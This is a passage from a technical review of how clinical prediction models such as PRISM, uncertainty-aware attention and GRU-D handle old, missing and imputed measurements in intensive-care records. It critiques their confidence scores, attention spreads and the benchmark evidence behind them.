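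### Using the score to weight values and compare patients

PRISM blends confidence back into attention:

$$a^* = \epsilon\,a + (1-\epsilon)\,C$$

It then combines the patient's values using the blended weight *a*\* instead of *a*. The model learns ε. If ε is 0.5, the old lactate gets a weight of 0.45 and the new temperature 0.10, so the correction narrows the gap but still leaves the old lactate with much more weight.

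When *g* is 1, *C* is always below *a* for a variable that staff have measured before, so blending lowers its weight, and more so if the value is old. But blending can raise the weight of a variable that nobody has measured. For example, if unmeasured potassium starts with an attention of 0.06, its weight rises to 0.18. The developers write that they added confidence to the attention step to "elevate low-confidence features' attention". This matches what happens to potassium, but it seems to contradict their aim of relying less on doubtful values.

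They also use confidence to judge how similar two patients are. Suppose two patients have the same lactate in their records, but one value is real and the other imputed. An ordinary distance measure treats them as a perfect match on lactate. PRISM adds a penalty:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{(1-\zeta)\,D + \zeta\,P}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{k=1}^{F} e^{\,1-C_{1k}}\; e^{\,1-C_{2k}}$$

Here *D* is the average squared difference between the model's representations of the two patients, *F* is the number of variables, and $C_{1k}$ and $C_{2k}$ are the two patients' confidence scores on variable *k*. The model learns ζ, which sets the balance between the two terms. A variable adds 1 to the sum if confidence in it is full for both patients and 7.4 if it is zero for both.

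The penalty has the same weakness as the score. Two patients with new temperatures, each with a confidence of 0.100, add 6.0 to the sum, while two patients with 10-hour-old lactates, each at 0.305, add 4.0. PRISM therefore treats the comparison based on old lactates as the safer one.

PRISM uses the similarities to connect each patient to a set of prototypes, which start as the centres of clusters of similar patients. The developers used 256 prototypes, each with an initial confidence of 1 on every variable. A neural network passes information along the connections, and PRISM combines the information from the prototypes with the patient's own representation before making a prediction. The developers call this indirect imputation because it supplements a sparse record with information from similar patients without filling in the missing values.

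### Does the score improve predictions?

The developers tested the parts of the confidence score by removing them and measuring how well the model predicted hospital deaths in MIMIC-IV. The measure was AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who died, and recall is the share of deaths the model flagged. A model that ranked patients at random would score about 9.6 out of 100, because 9.55% of the patients died. Each result below is the mean of five runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

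| Version of PRISM | AUPRC × 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither presence rate nor time since measurement | 54.42 ± 0.43 |
| Presence rate only | 55.11 ± 0.53 |
| Time since measurement only | 52.67 ± 2.52 |
| Both | 55.76 ± 0.90 |
| Both, plus prototypes | 55.92 ± 0.75 |

Using both signals raised the score by 1.34 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so random seeds probably don't explain the gain. The separate contributions are less clear, because adding time to a model that already had the presence rate raised the score by 0.65 points, which five noisy runs could produce by chance.

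Time since measurement is the better guide to whether a particular patient's value is out of date, but using it alone seemed to make predictions worse. The drop of 1.75 points could be noise, since that version varied far more between runs than any other. It could also come from variables that nobody had measured. Their *t* is infinite, which would give them a confidence of zero without the presence rate as a substitute. Either way, these results don't support the idea that PRISM improved by learning which values were old.

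Informative missingness could explain some of the gain, as it could for DATA-GRU, because the version with neither signal has no direct record of which values staff measured.

Results on other datasets support the claim that the full confidence component helps. When the developers fixed every confidence score at 1, the AUPRC for predicting death fell from 57.02 to 56.16 on MIMIC-III, with spreads of about 0.4. It fell from 50.41 to 46.92 on eICU and from 33.60 to 30.42 on a public set of 4,000 intensive-care stays, but the spreads there were around 3 points.

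The evidence for using confidence to compare patients is weaker. PRISM scored 55.92 on MIMIC-IV with its own similarity measure and between 55.38 and 55.59 with three standard ones, a difference smaller than PRISM's spread of 0.75. The PRISM paper also reports that the model's advantage over every other model tested was significant at *p* < 0.01. That is hard to reconcile with the last two rows of the table, where an ordinary t-test on five runs each would find no significant difference.

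### One patient's attention map

For one randomly chosen MIMIC-IV patient, the developers also plot the attention weights between every pair of variables as a grid, once without the confidence step and once with it. The rows for capillary refill, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and height fade in the second grid. These variables are missing from 99.64%, 93.62% and 99.61% of the data, respectively. The developers conclude that PRISM "accurately recognizes" variables with high missing rates, and present the faded rows as evidence that the model is interpretable.

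The developers supplied the missing rates, though, so the model didn't have to recognise anything. If nobody measured this patient's height, the formula sets the confidence for height to β times 0.0039. With β at 1 and ε at 0.5, blending would cut an attention weight of 0.06 to about 0.03. It would do the same for every patient without a recorded height, however close the imputed height was to the true one. The map confirms that the rule has its intended effect in this patient, but it doesn't test whether the rule is a good one.

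The direction of the weights also matters. A faded height row means that the model's representation of height draws less on the rest of the record. To check whether an imputed height was distorting the representation of blood pressure, a reader would need to look at the height column, and the developers don't describe any change there.

A more informative example would compare two patients, one with a measured oxygen fraction and one without. If the weight fell only in the patient without a measurement, the map would at least show that PRISM can weight the same variable differently depending on the record.

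### Should clinicians see the score?

The developers could fairly reply that they designed *C* to improve predictions, and that mixing relevance with reliability may be the best way to do that. A 10-hour-old lactate may well predict a patient's survival better than a new temperature, in which case the model should give it more weight. On this view, "confidence" is just a name for a number inside the network, and *C* should be judged by the rise in AUPRC.

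The reply works for the model's internal use of the number, but not for a display that tells a doctor how far to trust each value. Doctors could use such a display to decide which tests to repeat. In the example, a doctor who started with the lowest score would retake the temperature, which a nurse had just measured, and leave the lactate until last. But the lactate is probably the most useful test to repeat, because it is out of date and important to the prediction. PRISM's formula raises a value's confidence score when its attention weight is high, even though a high weight on an old value is a reason to get a newer one.

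The scale would also mislead readers. PRISM learns only from whether patients died or were readmitted, so nothing in training makes a confidence of 0.3 correspond to any particular size of error. When *g* is 1, even a new measurement with the maximum attention scores only 0.76. If nobody had recorded a patient's heart rate, it would still score 0.73, because heart rate is present in 73% of the MIMIC-III entries described earlier.

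In one experiment, PRISM's developers deliberately removed more data from MIMIC-IV, until 97.47% of values were missing. They knew the true values of the data they removed, so they could have checked whether low-confidence estimates were further from the truth. However, they report only how well the model predicted deaths, which it still did better than three competing models.

A hospital could avoid most of these problems by showing the components of the score separately. A doctor can better judge whether to trust a lactate value from "Lactate 2.6, measured 10 hours ago" than from "confidence 0.305", and the time is already in the record. If the display also showed how much the prediction depended on lactate, the doctor could see why a new test might be worthwhile.

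### Later work

*PRISM* first appeared online in September 2023 and then at CIKM, a conference on data and information management, in 2024. No independent group appears to have repeated the MIMIC-IV ablation or compared the confidence score with imputation errors.

The closest thing to an independent test of PRISM covers different tasks and does not examine the confidence score. *Diffmv* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with 15 existing ones, including PRISM, on coded diagnoses, procedures and medications, where an entire category could be missing from a visit. In predicting patients' conditions in MIMIC-III, PRISM had an AUPRC of 47.9, slightly below AdaCare (48.1) and M3Care (48.3). It had beaten both by about five points when its developers tested it on predicting deaths in MIMIC-III. On eICU, PRISM scored 90.5, the highest of the 15. PRISM therefore seems competitive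 when others test it, but its lead does not carry over to every task.

A more recent model keeps attention out of the reliability score altogether. Kim and Park (2026), in *ReTAMamba*, also carry the last value forward, and they give each value the weight

$$r = m + (1-m)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where *m* is the value's entry in the missingness mask and λ is a decay rate that the model learns for each variable. They force λ to be positive, so a measured value always gets a weight of 1 and a carried-forward one always gets less. With λ at 0.1, the new temperature would score 1 and the 10-hour-old lactate 0.37, however useful either was for predicting death. Here λ really does control how fast the weight falls, since it has no effect on a new measurement.

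Kim and Park use these weights to average the values in each stretch of time. A weighted average divides by the total weight, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and halving every weight in a stretch would leave the result almost unchanged. Kim and Park also give the model the average age of the data in each stretch, which can show that all of it is old.

On eICU, the learned decay rates were on average 24.3% higher for fast-changing signals, such as heart rate and blood pressure, than for slower ones, such as laboratory tests. A clinician would expect this, though the difference is modest. When the weight of a carried-forward laboratory result had fallen to 0.37, the weight of a heart rate of the same age would have been 0.29. The full model improved AUPRC by an average of 7.5% to 10.2% over strong competitors on three datasets, but that improvement reflects all of its parts,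 including a new way of ordering summaries of the record over time.

The weight still reflects a measurement's age rather than its error. Like DATA-GRU, the model gives every measurement a perfect score. It also gives two patients' 10-hour-old lactate measurements the same weight, whatever has happened to the patients since.

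## Does the spread of an attention weight say more than its size?

DATA-GRU and PRISM each give a value a single score, which mixes reliability with relevance. The uncertainty-aware attention that Heo and colleagues proposed in 2018 gives each weight an average size and a spread, which is how much the weight varies when the model computes it repeatedly for the same patient. The spread measures uncertainty about the weight and can be narrow even when the value is badly wrong, so the two numbers can't be relied on to separate relevance from reliability.

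### How a weight gets a spread

An earlier kind of random attention, developed for describing images, drew each weight from a Bernoulli distribution. The weight is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, and its variance is μ(1 − μ), so the average determines the spread. The standard deviation is always 0.5 for a weight that averages 0.5, and 0.22 for one that averages 0.95. Such a model therefore cannot represent certainty that a variable should get a middling weight.

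Heo and colleagues draw each attention score from a Gaussian and then squash it:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\ \sigma^2(x)\big), \qquad a = \pi(z)$$

Here *x* is the patient's record, *z* is the score, π is the squashing function and *a* is the weight. Separate parameters produce μ and σ, so they can vary independently from patient to patient. With a sigmoid and an average score of 0, about 95% of the weights fall between 0.45 and 0.55 when σ is 0.1, and between 0.02 and 0.98 when σ is 2.

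Passing scores through a sigmoid makes the spread of a weight depend partly on its size. With a σ of 0.5, scores within two standard deviations of an average of 0 give weights from 0.27 to 0.73, but the same range around an average of 4 gives weights from 0.95 to 0.99. A large weight can therefore look certain just because the sigmoid is flat there. Heo and colleagues built their model on RETAIN, whose softmax and tanh also flatten at the extremes.

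To measure the spread, the model processes the same record many times. Each run randomly switches off parts of the network (dropout) and draws new scores with Gaussian noise. Dropout represents uncertainty about the model's parameters, which more training data would reduce, while the Gaussian noise represents uncertainty specific to the patient. The final prediction is the average over the runs.

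### What training teaches the spread

An exact calculation of these distributions is impractical, so Heo and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces them with simpler ones and maximises a lower bound on the probability of the observed outcomes:

$$\log p(Y \mid X) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X, Z, \omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(Z)\,\|\,p(Z \mid X, \omega)\big]$$

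*Y* stands for the outcomes, *X* for the records, *Z* for the scores and ω for the network parameters that produce them. The *q* distributions are the simpler replacements, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second reduces to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The third is zero, because Heo and colleagues set *q(Z)* equal to the distribution the model already uses for the scores.

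Training therefore adjusts the spread, σ, using only patient outcomes. The formula does not compare σ with the error in a lactate or blood pressure measurement.

The first term alone would push every σ toward zero, because an average over several sets of scores can't beat the best single set. Weight decay counteracts this because the network outputs the logarithm of each variance, and shrinking the network's parameters moves that logarithm toward 0, or a variance of 1. Wide spreads would probably remain mainly where noise does little harm to the predictions.

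In a simplified model that multiplies each standardised value by its weight and adds up the results, the harm from a little noise in a weight grows with the square of the value. It is about 900 times greater at a standardised lactate of 3 than at 0.1. If the software filled a gap with the mean, the standardised value is 0 and the noise does no harm. The model could then give the imputed value's weight a wide spread, as a reader would hope, but it could do the same for a measured lactate that happened to be average.

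### Calibration and agreement with clinicians

Heo and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 intensive-care stays from PhysioNet, a public archive, and on two other sets of records. To measure expected calibration error, they grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. If a model is 90% confident about 100 patients and right about 80 of them, that group's error is 10 points. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data. The middle column shows results for a version whose spread does not depend on the patient.

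| Task | RETAIN | Fixed spread | Patient-dependent spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 7.23 | 5.03 | 4.22 |
| Stay under three days | 2.04 | 2.74 | 1.43 |
| Cardiac condition | 5.70 | 3.55 | 3.33 |
| Recovery from surgery | 4.89 | 4.87 | 4.46 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 5.45 | 4.51 | 3.61 |
| Sepsis | 3.05 | 2.04 | 1.78 |

Uncertainty-aware attention had a lower error than RETAIN on every task. But for predicting deaths, the fixed spread accounted for 2.20 of the 3.01 points of improvement, and it can't flag a doubtful value in a particular patient. The remaining 0.81 points are about the size of the reported uncertainty in either figure. Each PhysioNet test set had only about 400 patients, which makes calibration hard to measure. A diagram in the published version by Heo and colleagues gives an error of 2.31 for the same task, presumably from a single split.

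A fairer comparison gave RETAIN dropout sampling too, and let the models decline to predict when their answers varied too much over 30 runs. On sepsis, with the threshold set so that each model classified 70% of patients correctly, uncertainty-aware attention misclassified 0.80% of patients and RETAIN misclassified 2.51%. The models declined to predict for nearly all of the other 30%. This is good evidence that the sampled predictions help identify patients who need a second look, but it doesn't show which of a patient's values made the prediction uncertain.

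Heo and colleagues also compared the variables each model selected with those that clinicians had marked as meaningful. RETAIN selected 75% of the clinicians' variables (its sensitivity) and left out 68% of the others (its specificity). Uncertainty-aware attention scored 87% and 82%. The sample was one man and one woman from each of ten age groups, probably about 20 patients, with an average of 132 variables per record. Because many of those variables came from the same patient, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. The clinicians judged which variables mattered, not whether their values were accurate, so the result supports the plausibility of the weights but provides little evidence about reliability.

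### Corrupted and missing data

Heo and colleagues came closer to testing reliability in a supplementary experiment, where they added Gaussian noise to the PhysioNet data. They report that their model "captures 86% of noisy features" at a weight threshold of 0.01, compared with 59% for RETAIN. They don't define "captures", but it appears to mean that the corrupted feature's weight fell below 0.01. If so, the test used the weight's size, not its spread, and doesn't show whether the spread widens when data are bad.

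The 86% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many clean features fell below the threshold. A model that gave tiny weights to 86% of all features, whether or not they were corrupted, would catch just as many corrupted ones. Each record has 155 time steps, and RETAIN's visit weights add up to one, so at most 99 of them can exceed 0.01. If the test included the visit weight in a feature's weight, more than a third of the time steps would fall below the threshold regardless of data quality.

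The corruption appears to have been mild, since the AUC for death rose slightly with the added noise, from 0.765 to 0.769 for RETAIN and from 0.783 to 0.787 for uncertainty-aware attention. The noise did not increase uncertainty-aware attention's lead, which was 0.018 with and without it.

Heo and colleagues then raised the share of missing data from 92% to 97%, which means deleting about five-eighths of the measurements that remained.

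| Model | AUC, 92% missing | AUC, 97% missing |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 0.765 | 0.713 |
| Uncertainty-aware attention | 0.783 | 0.737 |
| The same, with noise in the final prediction too | 0.777 | 0.764 |

Uncertainty-aware attention lost nearly as much as RETAIN. The last version held up much better, but it models uncertainty in the prediction as well as in the weights. The paper gives no margins of error for the results at 97%, and the differences at 92% were already within the reported uncertainty of about 0.02. At most, these results suggest that modelling uncertainty helps with sparse records, and that the larger benefit comes from modelling it outside the attention step.

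### One patient's urine output

The most direct example of a spread flagging missing data is a single PhysioNet patient, whose record Heo and colleagues examined with a physician. These are four of the nine variables they show:

| Variable | First check | Second check | Current check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | No | No | Yes |
| Glasgow coma score | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Heart rate | 61 | 64 | 57 |
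| Urine output | Not recorded | Not recorded | 35 |

The patient had just gone onto a ventilator and become less conscious, both important signs of deterioration. Uncertainty-aware attention put weight on these two variables with little spread. All the models also attended to urine output, and Heo and colleagues suspected this was an artefact of the missing earlier entry. Their model gave urine output a wide spread, which they interpreted as uncertainty about its contribution. RETAIN's weights have no spread, and they describe the Bernoulli version's attention as noisy for nearly every variable, so only the Gaussian version's spread was useful as a warning about urine output.

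However, the urine output at the current check was the only real measurement in that row, and a reader who took the wide spread as a sign of an unreliable value would distrust it. A more reasonable conclusion is that a reading of 35 was ambiguous to the model without earlier readings to compare it with.

Heart rate also had a wide spread, though its row had no missing entries. Heo and colleagues attributed this to a rate of 57 being slightly outside the normal range but not decisive. If both explanations are right, a wide spread can come from a missing entry or from a reading of unclear significance, and the spread alone doesn't show which.

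The plot for this patient shows contributions to the prediction, which are the sampled weights multiplied by the variable's value. A variable whose value is far from average can therefore have widely scattered points even if its weight is no less certain than the others. A peer reviewer of the paper by Heo and colleagues raised a related concern, that irregular sampling in health records would confound the uncertainty estimate.

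### A certain weight on an uncertain value

The difference between uncertainty about a weight and uncertainty about a value can be written out for the simplified model. If a weight *a* and a value *x* vary independently, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar x$, the variance of their product is

$$\mathrm{Var}(ax) = \bar{x}^2\sigma_a^2 + \bar{a}^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_a^2\sigma_x^2$$

Uncertainty-aware attention samples only *a* and keeps *x* fixed at the recorded or imputed value, so it captures only the first term. The next table applies this to the earlier lactate example, where the weight at both times has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It treats the measured value as exact and takes the imputed value's variance from the Gaussian process.

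| Lactate | Value | Variance of value | Spread from weight alone | Full spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 9, measured | 1.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Hour 40, imputed | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The imputed lactate's contribution looks eleven times more certain than the measured one's if only the weight is considered. Once the formula includes the uncertainty in the value, the imputed lactate is nearly five times less certain. A trained model could learn a larger σ for imputed values, but it would need some way to recognise them, such as a missingness mask. The brain-imaging model described earlier also uses a method called "uncertainty-aware attention", but the variance in that method is the variance of the synthesised scan, so it measures uncertainty in the value.

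Good calibration of the predictions doesn't show that a wider spread means a less reliable input either. Suppose heart rate and lactate both have a value of 1 and an average weight of 0.5, and the standard deviations of their weights are 0.1 and 0.3. Swapping the two spreads leaves the distribution of the weighted sum unchanged, so the model makes the same prediction with the same calibration, but a reader would now distrust heart rate instead of lactate. Researchers can check predicted probabilities against patient outcomes and imputed values against hidden measurements, but they have no correct attention weights to compare with the model's.

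### Letting clinicians correct the weights

The same group later used the spread to decide which weights to show to physicians. *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a physician marks a variable as "attend", "not attend" or "don't know". The model summarises these marks and takes the summary as an extra input, so it can adjust its attention without retraining.

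In tests on data from yearly medical check-ups, RETAIN predicted heart failure with an AUC of 0.607. The 2018 model reached 0.623 after retraining on physicians' marks for randomly chosen patients and variables. The new model reached 0.641 with random choices and 0.661 when it chose which cases to show physicians. For a 30-year-old woman with cardiovascular disease, physicians judged that the model gave too much weight to age and cholesterol and too little to smoking. After further rounds of correction, the model predicted her disease correctly.

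The spread was a reasonable guide to which variables physicians should review. Choosing variables by spread gave an AUC of 0.656 for heart failure, compared with 0.659 for choosing them by how much setting their attention to zero changed the prediction, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. But the physicians were correcting how relevant the model considered a variable, not the accuracy of its value. If a cholesterol result was wrong because of a laboratory error, marking it "not attend" would wrongly teach the model that cholesterol mattered less for such a patient.

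### Newer models

Recent clinical models more often estimate uncertainty for the prediction than for each input's weight. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) estimates uncertainty in predicted hospital deaths so that doctors can review the doubtful cases. In *A Multi-target Bayesian Transformer Framework for Predicting Cardiovascular Disease Biomarkers during Pandemics*, Inekwe, Mkandawire and colleagues (2025) put randomness inside the attention step, but in a learned matrix that all patients share. They report uncertainty for the predicted biomarkers, such as cholesterol and blood pressure. Their final dataset covered 304 patients and excluded records with missing values, so their results can't show how the method treats imputed values.

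Outside medicine, *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026) also puts a Gaussian distribution on attention scores, and uses it to estimate uncertainty in the output. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) proposes to use uncertainty to lower the weight directly, by subtracting a penalty from each input's attention score:

$$\tilde{e} = e - \lambda U$$

*U* measures how much the input's internal representation varies under dropout. A penalty of 1 would divide an input's softmax weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. The paper describes the penalty as an optional feature and includes no test of it.

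*Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applies repeated sampling to a different kind of explanation, a mask that marks which variables and times matter most to a critical-care prediction. The method favours entries with high importance and low spread. Like the spread of an attention weight, this spread measures how stable the explanation is, not how accurate the patient's data are.

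### A test against hidden values

In *Lévy Attention*, Chatzis and Papadoulas (2026) compared uncertainty from an attention layer with the errors of estimated values. They hid 30% of the measurements in PhysioNet records and trained a model to estimate them. For each estimate, the attention layer measures how much relevant data is available and how much the attended values differ. For example, if it put equal weight on lactates of 4.1 and 2.6, the estimate would be 3.35 and their standard deviation would be 0.75, although the real calculation uses the model's internal representations of the values. The layer can also sample its attention repeatedly, which is the closest counterpart to Heo and colleagues' method.

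The table shows how well several signals ranked about 66,000 hidden values by the size of the model's error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering, and 0 would mean the signal was useless for ranking.

| Signal | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Time gap for the same variable | 0.02 |
| Amount of relevant data found | 0.07 |
| Spread over eight samples of the attention | 0.11 |
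| Disagreement among attended values | 0.21 |
| Variance from a model trained to estimate its own error | 0.49 |

The sampled spread was only weakly related to the errors. Disagreement did better, probably because it uses the values as well as the weights. Training a model to estimate its own error worked best, though that model's average error was 14% higher. The time gap may have done poorly because all variables were ranked together, and a long gap matters less for a stable variable than for a volatile one.

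This setting favoured attention because the model was trained to predict the missing values themselves. In a model trained to predict death, attention has no such direct connection to the accuracy of a lactate value. The hidden values also came from tests that staff had chosen to order, and the errors may differ for tests that nobody ordered.

Disagreement was more useful for comparing whole patients. Chatzis and Papadoulas averaged it over each patient's hidden values in 3,383 new records and found a rank correlation of 0.43 with the patient's average error. The 10% of patients with the highest disagreement had errors about 30% above average.

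## Why might a model attend strongly to a value nobody measured?

Because doctors tend to order lactate tests for patients they are worried about, a patient with no result is more likely to survive. A model that learns this pattern, known as informative missingness, may give a large attention weight to an imputed lactate value because nobody measured it, even if the value is badly wrong.

### What a gap can reveal

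Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks based on attention architecture are robust to data missingness*, compared missing data in survivors and in patients who died, using 65,623 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. Lactate, bilirubin and liver enzymes were missing more often in survivors. Ventilator settings were too, because 37% of survivors had been on a ventilator, compared with 61% of those who died. These figures imply that about 16% of ventilated patients died, compared with 7% of the others. A patient who isn't on a ventilator has no true setting, so an imputed one can't be accurate or inaccurate, but the fact that the setting is missing still helps predict survival.

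The decision to order a test is sometimes more useful than the result. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber, which found that for many laboratory tests, the timing of the request predicted three-year mortality better than the result did.

In a constructed example, a hospital measures lactate in 400 of its 1,000 patients. The results average 3.0, so mean imputation puts 3.0 in the other 600 records.

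| Patients | Lactate in the record | True lactate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, measured | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 (5%) |
| 200, measured | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 (15%) |
| 100, measured | 4.5 | 4.5 | 30 (30%) |
| 600, not measured | 3.0 | 1.2 on average | 12 (2%) |

The imputed lactate is too high by an average of 1.8, but knowing that it is imputed still helps predict risk, because patients with an imputed 3.0 have a 2% risk of death and patients with a measured 3.0 have a 16% risk. A model that couldn't distinguish the two groups would predict a risk of about 5% for all 800 patients, since 42 of them died. That is a third of the true risk for those with a measured 3.0.

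Better imputation wouldn't fully solve this. If the software filled in the correct 1.2, the model would probably treat these patients like the measured ones with low lactate, 5% of whom died. But doctors who skip the test have usually seen other signs that the patient is well, and the lactate value doesn't capture all of those signs.

A large weight on the imputed lactate can lower the predicted risk even in a model that applies softmax weights directly to standardised values. The mean-filled lactate is zero after standardisation, so it adds nothing to the sum, but it takes weight from the other inputs. Suppose the only other input is a heart rate two standard deviations above average, and a higher sum means a higher risk. With equal weights the sum is 1.0, and with a weight of 0.8 on the missing lactate it is 0.4. The larger weight would be appropriate in this hospital, but it would not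 show that the lactate of 3.0 was reliable.

### Detecting a gap without a mask

A model may not need a missingness mask to identify which values were missing. If missing lactates are replaced with the mean, 3.017, and the laboratory reports one decimal place, every 3.017 in the table is imputed. Digitale and colleagues note that mean imputation, by filling gaps with a constant, creates patterns that machine learning can exploit.

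Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found such a pattern in a model that predicts death in intensive care. Their additive models learn a curve for each variable and add up the contributions, so a researcher can inspect each curve separately. One variable was the P/F ratio, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A low ratio means the lungs are working poorly. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and the software had filled in the average of the measured values, 323.6.

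The risk curve dropped sharply at about 323 and was higher on either side. Chen and colleagues explain that clinicians often pinch a fingertip and skip the blood test if the colour returns quickly, so the model had learned that patients at 323.6 were mostly healthy people nobody had tested. This barely affected its overall accuracy, but the model would underestimate the risk for a patient with a measured ratio of 323. They then wrote a program to look for such spikes, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous variables in the dataset.

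More sophisticated imputation, using random-forest and nearest-neighbour methods, spread the problem over a wider range. These methods gave the untested patients varied ratios, which lowered the predicted risk for measured patients with ratios between 0 and 800. Chen and colleagues believe the untested patients' true ratios were probably near 1,000. That seems too high, since a healthy person breathing room air has a ratio of about 450, but the untested patients clearly did better than expected from their imputed ratios.

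Chen and colleagues added a large constant to every imputed value so that the model could learn separate curves for measured and imputed ratios. They then subtracted the constant and plotted both curves on the same axis. The curve for the forest-imputed ratios was much lower than the curve for the measured ones. The model therefore predicted a different risk for the same ratio depending on whether staff had measured it.

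A model may also use one missing value to infer that another is missing. Chen and colleagues predicted whether sodium was missing with an AUC of at least 0.98, mainly from whether bilirubin was missing. The larger blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium. Hiding the mask for sodium would therefore do little to hide that sodium was missing if the model could still tell when bilirubin was missing.

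### How GRU-D uses gaps

GRU-D, the recurrent network from Che and colleagues, handles an ageing value and the information in its absence separately. For a missing value, it calculates

$$\gamma = \exp\{-\max(0,\; W\delta + b)\}, \qquad \hat{x} = \gamma\,x_{last} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{x}$$

where δ is the time since the last measurement, $x_{last}$ is that measurement, and $\bar{x}$ is the training average. The model learns *W* and *b* for each variable. Suppose *W* is 0.1 per hour, *b* is 0, the average lactate is 2.0, and the patient's last lactate was 4.1. After ten hours γ is 0.37, and the model uses a lactate of 2.8.

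A second set of decay rates shrinks the network's hidden state as the gaps between measurements grow. The network also receives the missingness mask directly at every step. It can therefore rely less on the old 4.1 and still use the fact that nobody repeated the test. GRU-D has no attention weights, but γ acts like a weight on the last measurement.

Che and colleagues tested the components on 19,714 MIMIC-III admissions. An ordinary recurrent network with mean-filled gaps predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.825. Adding the time since measurement raised the AUC to 0.827, adding the mask instead raised it to 0.837, and adding both raised it to 0.838. GRU-D reached 0.853. The mask seems to account for most of the gain from the extra inputs, although the reported spreads of about 0.01 are as large as that gain.

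The GRU-D paper's clearest test used recordings of hand gestures, which had no missing values. The researchers deleted values in four ways, keeping the missing rates similar but varying how strongly the gaps correlated with the type of gesture. A network that took the mask (which marks missing values) and the time since measurement as inputs improved as the correlation rose, but did badly when the correlation was low. GRU-D did well in all four cases. A plain mask can therefore hurt predictions when the gaps carry no information.

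The network with mean-filled gaps and no mask performed about the same in all four cases, so a constant fill-in value doesn't guarantee that a model will detect and use the gaps. Chen and colleagues built their additive models from decision trees, which can isolate a narrow range around 323.6. A recurrent network computes smoother functions, which probably makes this harder.

### How much the mask helps

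*Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 methods on 13 prediction tasks, using data from French trauma centres, MIMIC-III, the UK Biobank and an American health survey. Adding a mask that marks missing values improved the average rank of every imputation method paired with one. Mean imputation went from 7.5 to 5.2, where 1 is best, and an iterative method that predicts each variable from the others went from 9.0 to 6.0. All the models were boosted trees, which can in principle recognise a constant filled in for missing values, so the mask helped even where it was partly redundant.

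They also shuffled each variable's values among patients and measured how much less accurate the predictions became. The loss of accuracy was unrelated to how often the variable was missing, and variables missing for more than 80% of patients seemed as important as the rest. We therefore can't assume that a model will neglect a column of mostly imputed values.

This result is limited because Perez-Lebel and colleagues chose the variables for each task before the comparison, either from expert advice or by testing their association with the outcome. That selection may have removed sparse variables with little predictive value.

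Gao and colleagues compared methods for predicting bloodstream infections within seven days in patients with central venous catheters (tubes placed in a large vein), using 30,862 catheter episodes from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Filling gaps with fixed values and flagging each one reached an AUC of 0.782 at best, compared with 0.776 for filling them with the median or most common value without flags and 0.768 for regression imputation. Combining flags with more elaborate imputation raised the best result only to 0.783.

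The differences are small, but poor estimates of the missing values by the elaborate methods don't explain them. For most variables, the random-forest method had less than half the squared error of mean imputation. It still predicted infections less well than fixed values with flags, so more accurate inputs didn't produce better predictions here.

The benefit also depends on when the model makes its prediction. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) used 48,336 records to compare a recurrent network with and without a mask. The table shows the network's AUC on each task.

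| Prediction | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Length of stay, split at three days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis, from the whole record | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, updated every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The mask helped most in predicting length of stay, which depends on hospital routines as well as illness. It helped in predicting sepsis when the network could use the whole record, which may include tests that staff ordered because they already suspected sepsis. In the hourly predictions, the mask led to earlier detection but also more false alarms, and the AUC was slightly lower.

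### Three networks with different attention

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the handling of missing values affects attention. They trained three networks to predict death using data from the first 24 hours of intensive care, and tested them on 150,753 eICU stays. One network excluded missing variables from attention, another filled in missing values by regression, and the third replaced them with zeros and flagged them. The network with flags had the highest AUC, at 0.869.

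All three networks turn each variable's name and value into a short vector, which produces a key *k*. The attention score for variable *i* is

$$s_i = \frac{q\,k_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *d* is the length of the key and *q* is a learned vector that is the same for every patient. Each network computes softmax weights from such scores seven times in parallel, with different learned parameters.

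This formula implies that neither network's score for a missing lactate can reflect how accurately that patient's lactate could have been estimated, though Zeng and colleagues do not spell this out. In the network with regression imputation, a measured lactate of 2.6 and an imputed 2.6 have the same key and therefore the same score. Their weights can differ only because the patients' other variables differ. In the network with flags, every missing lactate has a value of zero and a flag of one, so its score is the same for every patient.

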